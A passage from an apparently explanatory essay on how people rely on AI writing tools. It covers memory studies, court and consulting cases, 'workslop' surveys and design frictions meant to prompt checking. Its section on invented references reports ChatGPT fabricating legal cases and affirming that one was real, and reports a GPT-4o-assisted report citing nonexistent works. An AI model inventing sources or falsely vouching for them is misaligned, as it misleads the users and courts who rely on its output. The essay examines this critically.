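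These were short puzzles with little at stake, and participants had no professional knowledge to draw on. An analyst who has worked with rainfall data for years should find a wrong water level easier to spot, but expertise may not be enough. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) summarizes a study by Choi and colleagues in which experts labeled data with suggestions from a language model. Their speed rose by 133.5%, but their decisions shifted towards the model's, and they overlooked several rare but important concepts.

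AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate. Analysts sometimes need to report that the records don't settle a question, and a fluent AI draft can make that harder to write.

### What writers remember

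*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of memory and AI writing. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each, on topics such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. They wore headsets that recorded their brains' electrical activity, and answered questions about each essay right after writing it.

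After the first essay, none of the ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their own text. In later sessions, when they knew the question was coming, most could.

| Could not quote a sentence correctly | First essay | Second essay | Third essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Search engine | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| No tools | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

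This pattern suggests that the ChatGPT users were able to remember their essays but didn't pay enough attention until they had a reason to. The finding is relevant to people who sign documents, because nobody usually warns them that they will have to explain the text later. ChatGPT users were also less likely to regard the first essay as fully their own (nine did, compared with 16 of those who wrote without tools).

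The brain recordings attracted more attention, but they are harder to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, the extent to which activity in different brain regions appears to be linked. It was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. Kosmyna said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that stronger connectivity can be a sign of close engagement, but also of inefficient thinking or overload. She added that the study didn't find "dumbness in the brain" and can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think.

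Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) describe more serious problems in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance.

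Stanković and colleagues also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good measure of learning, since a writer can understand an argument without remembering its wording. The interviewers asked people to summarize their main points, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report the results. People who used a search engine remembered their essays about as well as those with no tools, so outside help doesn't always weaken memory.

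In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions and rewrote an essay on one of their earlier topics. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and those who had written alone now used ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately. Given that contradiction and only nine people in each group, the session is no basis for advice, including the lesson many readers took from it, that it is better to write alone first and use AI afterwards.

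The study therefore supports the narrow conclusion that people who write a short essay with ChatGPT, and don't expect questions about it, are likely to remember little of its wording a few minutes later. This fits the experiments in which programmers understood AI-written code less well than their own. A professional who spends two weeks on a report and revises it several times may remember much more.

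### Invented cases and references

Courts provide some of the clearest records of what happens when checking fails. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in federal court in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using AI for assistance is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

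Looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes, so the lawyers failed to do an easy check. By signing the brief, LoDuca vouched for it to the court, but he was relying on Schwartz, who was relying on ChatGPT. The same thing can happen in any office where each person assumes that someone before them has checked the work.

Paid consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on a computer system used to penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. One was a book credited to a colleague, and he was suspicious because he knew the field and had never heard of it. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected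 version, in which it disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

The government department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but references let readers check an argument without having to trust its authors. Once some references turn out to be false, readers have good reason to doubt the rest.

Neither case shows how often such errors happen. Lists of known cases leave out the errors that nobody caught, and nobody knows how many briefs and reports people have written with AI and checked properly. A list could be growing because lawyers have become more careless, because more of them use AI, or because judges and opponents now look for invented citations. Invented citations are relatively easy to prove. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is harder to detect, and a weak argument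 built on accurate sources may never appear on a list.

### Polished work that colleagues must repair

Colleagues fix many failures before they reach a court or a newspaper. BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularized the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In September 2025, they published a survey in the *Harvard Business Review* of 1,150 full-time US employees. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and these employees spent an average of almost two hours dealing with each case.

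The researchers used the employees' time estimates and salaries to put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected. In a company of 10,000 people, that comes to about $9 million a year:

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

The sum is less precise than it looks, because it depends on employees remembering how long they spent on documents that had annoyed them and guessing whether AI had produced them. Nobody examined the documents. People also sent each other long, empty reports before AI, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since it sells services meant to improve how people work together.

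Even so, the survey draws attention to the time colleagues spend on drafts that their authors didn't check, which most studies of writing speed leave out. Such drafts may also damage working relationships, since about half of the respondents thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability after receiving workslop.

### People who stay engaged

Some people remain critical when they use AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less affected by the AI's wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were misled more often. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who generally reflected on their work were more likely to report thinking critically when they used AI. Both findings compare different people, so they don't show that training would make people more critical.

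The order of work is easier to change. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a study by Wong and Qiu in which participants who came up with their own ideas first, then used ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them, did best on a later task without AI. This supports thinking before prompting better than the fourth session of the MIT study does, though the study measured later performance rather than whether people noticed errors.

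Starting alone also helps because an early answer from AI can narrow what people consider. Zhi and colleagues, whose work Chen and Gero also summarize, found that early access to a model could anchor people to particular information and positions. People who began independently could show stronger critical thinking if they had enough time. The engineer could spend ten minutes listing the main risks at the site before she asks for a draft. If her list includes groundwater and the draft doesn't, she will notice the omission, whereas she might never have thought of groundwater if she had read the draft first.

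Users can also ask the model to criticize their work instead of writing it, so that they remain the author and can reject bad suggestions. Forty people in the survey by Lee and colleagues valued AI for feedback they couldn't otherwise get. One used to need several rounds of comments from other people, but now asked AI for alternative versions and compared them. In Anthropic's data, however, users told Claude how to interact with them (for example, to push back on wrong assumptions) in only 30% of conversations.

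### Tools that slow people down

Designers have tried to build such habits into the tools. Chen and Gero had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six deliberately inconvenient ones:

- One required prompts of at least 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt.
- One made users draft their own answer before it replied.
- One blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once.
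- One showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time.
- One replied with a single sentence per turn.
- One only asked questions.

All six made people feel more ownership of their text, but also increased their workload and the time they took. The effects on memory were less consistent. Extra effort helped when it kept people working on the text itself, for example by forming ideas or piecing together an answer, but hindered them when they were mainly struggling with the controls. The same restriction could help one person and hinder another, depending on how they worked. A stronger sense of ownership doesn't make a text more accurate, and the researchers did not test whether people caught more errors.

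Some evidence suggests that delays reduce blind trust. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to wait for the AI's output or interact with it first than when they just received an explanation. Explanations can even increase reliance on wrong answers, because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources.

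Source links are therefore more promising than explanations, but they help most when somebody opens them, because a link can lead to a real document that doesn't support the sentence beside it. An engineering firm could ask the person who drafts a report to note the exact page or row behind each figure, so the senior engineer can check several in a few minutes. She would still have to judge the argument herself, for example by writing down what she thinks the figures imply before she reads the report's conclusion, then comparing the two.
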